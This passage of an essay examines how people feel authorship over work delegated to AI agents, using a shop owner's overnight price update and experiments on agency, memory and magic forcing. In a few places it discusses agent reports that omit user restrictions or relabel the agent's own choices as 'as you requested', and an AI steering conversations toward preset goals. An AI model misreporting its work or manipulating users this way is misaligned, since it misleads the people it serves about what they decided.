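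The agent could do better still by changing the price as soon as the owner answers and showing the new price on the owner's phone. The owner would then see the effect within seconds of tapping, and experiments have found that people have a clear sense of agency over effects that follow that quickly. The owner would feel this agency over the price change, but any sense of having brought in the orders would still depend on a judgment the next morning.

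The message needs a rule for what happens if the owner doesn't reply. If the agent goes ahead with the approved price after five minutes, the message only gives notice of the change, and the owner may not see it in time. If the agent holds back the whole update, one doubtful price delays all the others. Updating everything except the doubtful product limits the harm in both cases. The owner could then decide on that price in the morning without having lost money on it overnight.

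If the owner taps the first option without reading, the check-in may do more harm than good. The log will show a second approval, given five minutes before the act and after an explicit warning. Customers, an accountant or a business partner could reasonably hold that approval against the owner, who may feel no more like the author of the orders than without the message.

### Announcing the finishing time

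An agent could also state at 18:00 when it expects to act. This wouldn't shorten the delay, but the person would expect it, and earlier work on causal learning found that people handle delays of a few seconds better when they expect them. Unexpected delays frustrate people, and messages that explain a delay help, but Kirmayr and colleagues say it's unclear whether these findings apply to agents, whose users know that the work takes time.

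Users of agents often don't know precisely how long a run will take. One of Pu and colleagues' interviewees said a run might end "within five seconds, or like an hour". In the Claude Code figures, the longest turn in a thousand lasts more than 50 times as long as the median one, so any single estimate will sometimes be badly wrong.

A wrong estimate of when the agent will act could weaken the link it was meant to support. Suppose the owner finds a changed price in the morning and at first thinks it equally likely that the agent or an unrelated cause changed it. An unrelated change could have come at any time in the 14 hours since the approval. Suppose also that when the agent announces 21:30, it makes its change between 21:00 and 22:00 on 70% of evenings and at some other time in those 14 hours on the remaining 30%.

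| What the owner knows | Chance that the agent made the change |
|---|---|
| No announced time, and the agent might have acted at any hour | 50% |
| Announced for 21:30, change came between 21:00 and 22:00 | 91% |
| Announced for 21:30, change came at another time | 24% |

If the agent announces when it will change the price and the change happens then, the owner has much more reason to attribute it to the run they approved. They have less reason to do so when the change misses the announced time than when the agent announces nothing. These numbers are invented and concern only which cause the owner infers. An owner who knows that the agent changed the price when it said it would may still not feel that the change was their own act.

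The practical benefit is more certain. An owner who knows at 18:00 that a question may come at about 21:25 can keep the phone at hand and decide in advance whether to answer it. A range such as "between 21:00 and 22:00" would be safer than an exact time. If the run falls behind, the agent can send a corrected estimate, though this adds an interruption.

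## Do outcome reports restore the link after the run?

An outcome report can probably strengthen a person's judgment that they caused a result, because people form that judgment partly from what they learn after acting. It can't bring back the feeling of agency, and it gives no control over a run that has ended. None of the experiments below tested a report on an agent's work. In most of them, the later information came within seconds of the act. In one, people worked with a chatbot and answered questions about that work roughly a week later.

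### Judgments that change after the act

When people have little basis for predicting an outcome, the outcome has more influence on how they experience the action. *Awareness of action* (Moore and Haggard, 2008) reports an experiment in which a hard-to-predict tone changed when people perceived a key press they had already made.

In *Feelings of control*, Moore, Lagnado and colleagues tested whether this effect depends on a causal link. Their 38 participants watched a Libet clock and chose on each trial whether to press a key. A tone could follow a press after 250 ms, but it could also sound when they did nothing. The strength of the link, called the contingency (Δp), is the probability of a tone after a press minus its probability without one.

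In one group, the tone followed half of the presses. In one condition it never sounded without a press (Δp = 0.5), and in the other it also sounded on half of the trials without a press (Δp = 0). When a tone followed a press, the perceived time of the press moved 8 ms toward the tone in the first condition and 5 ms away from it in the second. This 13 ms difference was reliable but tiny, and it concerns binding rather than felt authorship.

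Ratings provide more direct evidence. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), 22 people used two keys to steer a dot toward a square. The dot responded to each key press after 250 or 750 ms. The square switched between white and blue at random, and a trial counted as a success only if the dot arrived while the square was white. Participants couldn't time their arrival that precisely, so success was largely luck. They averaged 50 successes and 48 failures, not counting trials that ended when the dot hit an obstacle. After each trial, the word "Success" or "Fail" appeared for 1.2 seconds, and participants rated their control over the dot from 0 to 100.

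Ratings were higher after a success, although successful and failed trials required about the same time and number of key presses. The longer delay also lowered ratings, but success or failure had a larger effect, accounting for 69% of the variance that other factors left unexplained, compared with 44% for delay.

Two details limit what this shows about reports. Participants could see the square's color when they arrived, so the effect may come from the result itself rather than the word on the screen. The experimenters had also warned them that the computer might ignore some key presses, though it never did, so participants who failed had a reason to suspect the computer.

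### What the report needs to contain

People can't judge whether a result matches their intention unless they know what they intended. By 08:00 the shop owner may remember approving a price update but not its terms, so the report should quote the instruction word for word. It should also list the choices the agent made, because people in the delegation experiments claimed more responsibility when they had decided exactly what should happen. Then it should give the results and show which choice led to which result.

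Suppose that the owner told the agent to match the lowest competitor price on 42 products, and that no competitor sells the shop's steel kettle. A report that only lists results might read:

> The price update finished at 21:30 and changed 42 prices. The shop received 17 orders overnight, including six for the steel kettle at €19. The kettle costs the shop €24, so the shop lost €30 on those six.

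A report that traces the results to the approval might read:

> At 18:00, you told the agent to "Match the lowest competitor price on all 42 products." The agent found 41 of the products at competitors and matched their prices. Eleven orders came in at those prices. No competitor sells the steel kettle, so the agent priced it at €19, the price of a smaller kettle. Your instruction did not cover this case. Six orders came in at that price, at a loss of €30.

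After the first report, the owner knows that they approved an update that lost money on the kettle, but they can't tell whether the €19 was in the plan they approved. After the second, they can see that their instruction determined the prices of eleven orders and that the agent chose the price of the other six. The second report might therefore strengthen felt authorship over the eleven orders and weaken it over the six. The owner would still be answerable to the customers for all 17.

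To connect a price change to sales, the owner also needs to know what happens without one. Suppose sales rise on six of eight evenings when the agent updates prices and on five of eight evenings when it doesn't. Δp is 0.75 − 0.625 = 0.125, so the updates make little difference. A report covering only the evenings with updates would show sales rising three times out of four, and the owner might greatly overestimate the updates' effect. Moore and colleagues found that people use such comparisons when they have them, since tones on trials without a press affected how participants experienced the presses they made.

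### Memory for who did what

Without a record, people often misremember what they contributed to work they did with AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write one sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About six days later, they saw their sentences again and said whether they had produced each idea, and each sentence, alone or with AI.

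| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had written their own sentence about an idea from the chatbot, they usually claimed the idea as their own, so they identified its source less accurately than the 50% expected from guessing. They were nearly as confident about these answers as about the others, averaging 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had worked entirely alone. When the idea and the sentence had different sources, participants' confidence didn't indicate whether their answers were correct.

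Zindulka and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that when participants recognized an item, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, favoring "my own" for ideas and "with AI" for sentences.

Handing a task to an agent most resembles the third row, in which the person has the idea and the AI carries it out. Editing a plan that the agent proposed is closer to the second. The comparison is loose because participants produced 40 small items in one session, and fewer than one in ten guessed beforehand that the second session would test their memory, whereas a shop owner approves one plan that affects their income. The study also tested memory of who contributed what, and that memory can be wrong even when someone has a strong sense of authorship.

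Still, it's risky to rely on the owner to remember which choices were theirs. Over half of the participants said features such as tone, grammar or length had helped them decide who wrote a sentence. An agent that paraphrases the owner's instruction in its own style removes those clues. Software can instead record contributions as people make them. Zindulka and colleagues point to HaLLMark, a writing tool that keeps a history of the writer's prompts and the AI's contributions, and IdeationWeb, which gives human and AI ideas different colors. Their experiment didn't let participants consult such a record, so it doesn't show how much one would help.

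### Credit for gains and distance from losses

People tend to claim good results more readily than bad ones. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* (Kaiser, Buciuman and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments that compared pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. Most of the experiments that asked people to rate their agency found higher ratings after pleasant outcomes, whether these were sounds, facial expressions, gambling results or feedback on a movement task. Unpleasant feelings alone may not be enough to lower ratings, since in one experiment a stressful task didn't change people's ratings of agency over neutral outcomes.

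The evidence from binding is less consistent. *It's Not My Fault* (Takahata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2012) tested monetary gains and losses and found weaker binding after losses. But Kaiser and colleagues list five studies that found no effect of good or bad outcomes on binding. Three of these, including two gambling studies, did find the effect in people's ratings. According to *Effects of emotional valence on sense of agency require a predictive model*, the effect arises only when people can predict whether the outcome will be good or bad, but Kaiser and colleagues cite two studies that found it only when people couldn't. Given the problems with binding, the ratings are better evidence here, though they are more easily biased by people's wish to look good.

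Taking more credit for success is partly reasonable, since someone who gets what they aimed for has some evidence that their actions worked. That doesn't explain the results of Oishi and colleagues, because success depended mostly on when the square changed color. When the task was harder, with four obstacles instead of one, people felt more in control after succeeding and less in control after failing.

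The owner may likewise take credit for the eleven profitable orders and blame the agent for the six others, even if the €19 was in the plan they approved. A report could give the instruction and the agent's choices before the results, as the second example does, so the owner first learns who decided what. This might reduce the bias, but none of the studies in the review tested the order of information in a report.

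### When the report is wrong

False information about an act can reverse people's judgments about whether they caused its outcome. Kumar, Manjaly and Miyapuram (2014), in *Feedback about action performed can alter the sense of self-agency*, first taught 15 people that one key produced one tone and another key a different tone. Participants then had to press the key that matched the middle letter in a row of five. After each press, they saw a green tick or a red cross, then heard a tone less than half a second after pressing the key. The tick or cross was false on 40% of trials. Participants said whether they had produced the tone, and the researchers scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The averages below cover only trials with a correct key press.

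| Tone | After a true mark | After a false mark |
|---|---|---|
| The tone for the key they pressed | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| The tone for the other key | 0.18 | 0.68 |

After a false cross, participants apparently concluded that they had pressed the wrong key. They then said they had caused the other tone, not the one their key normally produced. A second experiment had nearly the same result. Its participants pressed the correct key on about 95% of trials but afterwards estimated that they had been right on only 66%.

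Participants in this experiment trusted the marks over their memory of a press made a moment before. A shop owner reading about an approval from the previous evening has an even weaker memory to weigh against the report. But the mark came before the tone, and Kumar and colleagues think it worked by changing which tone participants expected. A report comes after the outcome, so it can't work that way.

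People may even defend choices they didn't make. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) describes experiments on choice blindness, in which researchers presented participants with something other than what they had chosen. Participants could miss the switch and give reasons for the choice they had supposedly made. Similarly, an owner who reads that they approved a price of €19 might explain why they wanted it.

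Salle and colleagues found that the summaries agents wrote for their own use lost about one user instruction in five. That rate can't be assumed for outcome reports, which have a different purpose and reader. But an agent that writes its report from such a summary can't mention a restriction that the summary left out, and may describe a breach of it as ordinary work.

An invented example shows what a wrong report could do to the owner's judgment. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 30% chance that the €19 was in the plan they approved. The report attributes the price to the plan, and the owner believes that such reports are right nine times out of ten, whether or not the price was in the plan. The chance that it was in the plan then rises to:

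(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

The owner should now think they probably chose the price themselves. If agents wrongly attributed their own choices to the plan 40% of the time instead of 10%, the chance that the owner chose it would be only 49%. The owner usually can't know which error rate applies, so the report should link to the plan exactly as the owner approved it, and the software should fill in prices and times from its logs rather than from the agent's account.

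### Felt authorship without control

By 08:00 the orders have come in, and a report can't give the owner any more control over them. If it strengthens felt authorship anyway, the owner may accept blame for something the agent decided.

Toida analyzes forcing, a family of magic techniques that offer spectators a choice while steering them to a particular card or outcome. His paper is theoretical, but it draws on experiments in which people felt free although a magician had influenced the result. In one technique, a spectator cuts the deck wherever they like, but the position of the cut doesn't affect which card the magician reveals. Many participants don't notice this and feel they controlled the outcome.

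In another technique, called equivoque, the spectator picks an item and the magician then decides whether that meant keeping or discarding it. Spectators still report a sense of choice and freedom. An outcome report could reinterpret an approval in a similar way. If the agent writes "as you requested, the kettle's price is now €19", it decides after the fact what the owner's instruction meant. The claim is easier to accept because the owner did give an instruction.

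The effect also occurs outside card tricks. Toida cites a 2026 study by Wen, Cao and others in which an AI steered conversations toward a preset goal and people still reported fairly high agency. In the game in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, players felt more agency when a computer ignored their wrong commands. It ignored between 31.5% and 50.4% of all commands, depending on the delay. Telling people about the help may not be enough to prevent this. Oishi and colleagues describe a later experiment by Inoue and others in which players felt more agency when the computer assisted them, even though they knew before each trial whether it would.

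Strong felt authorship is therefore not evidence that the person was in control, and Toida adds that it doesn't make the influence ethical either. It could also do harm, because an owner who feels in control of the agent's work may see less reason to read the next plan. Kaiser and colleagues note that people with a gambling addiction can have an unrealistic sense of control over chance outcomes.

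However, felt agency often does respond to real evidence. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) tracked people's movements while they judged whether they were controlling a cursor, which either followed their movements or took an independent path. They found that people could falsely feel in control simply because the independent cursor happened to move in step with them. On this account, people are sensitive to correlations that are sometimes accidental. Accurate information about which results followed from which choices should then make their judgments more accurate.

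An outcome report should therefore aim to make felt authorship accurate, even if that weakens it. The report that traces the kettle's price to the agent does this by giving the owner reason to claim eleven orders and disclaim the decision behind the other six. Putting "as you requested" before every result would increase felt authorship without making it more accurate.

### The next instruction

Another argument for outcome reports is that they give people control over the next run, though the evidence for this is indirect. For example, an owner who learns why the kettle lost money can write a better instruction that evening.

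The 16-day experiment on the imagined medicine is the evidence closest to the timescale of an agent's run. It suggests that people can use news that arrives the next day to improve their expectations, but its participants made predictions rather than giving instructions.

Laboratory studies of errors cover only seconds. Kaiser and colleagues cite two experiments on learning from reward in which binding was stronger on the trial after negative feedback. One interpretation is that after an error, people exert more control over their next action and feel more agency with it. The experiments measured binding, so they provide little evidence about felt authorship, and stronger binding doesn't mean a better decision.

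Kaiser and colleagues also propose, as a preliminary model, that a stronger sense of agency makes people more sensitive to feedback on their performance and so better at adjusting what they do. If so, strengthening felt authorship could help the owner learn from a report. But the model also implies that if people feel less agency over bad results, they will pay less attention to the feedback they could learn most from.

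Making people aware that they are deciding may also help. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) laid four face-down cards in a row and asked people to push one forward. Magicians expect most people to choose the third from the left, which is easy to reach. Overall, 52% chose it, compared with 25% expected by chance, and they were unaware of the pattern in their choice. The technique worked less well when the experimenters explicitly told people that they were making a decision. A report that ends with a specific question for the next run might likewise prompt more thought than a button marked "run again".

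People who notice that an AI is leading can also try to take back control. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), one of the 22 participants described deciding to start topics instead of always following the chatbot's lead. This is a single comment about conversation, but it covers what the person did next as well as how they felt.

None of these studies had people read a report on an agent's work and then instruct the agent again, so the size of any improvement is unknown. How much a report helps will also depend on what it contains. With the list of results, the shop owner can correct the price of the kettle. With the traced report, they can also see the gap in their instruction and add a rule that a product keeps its old price if no competitor sells it. If the agent follows the rule, every such product will keep its old price the following night, whether or not the owner feels more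 like the author of the first night's orders.
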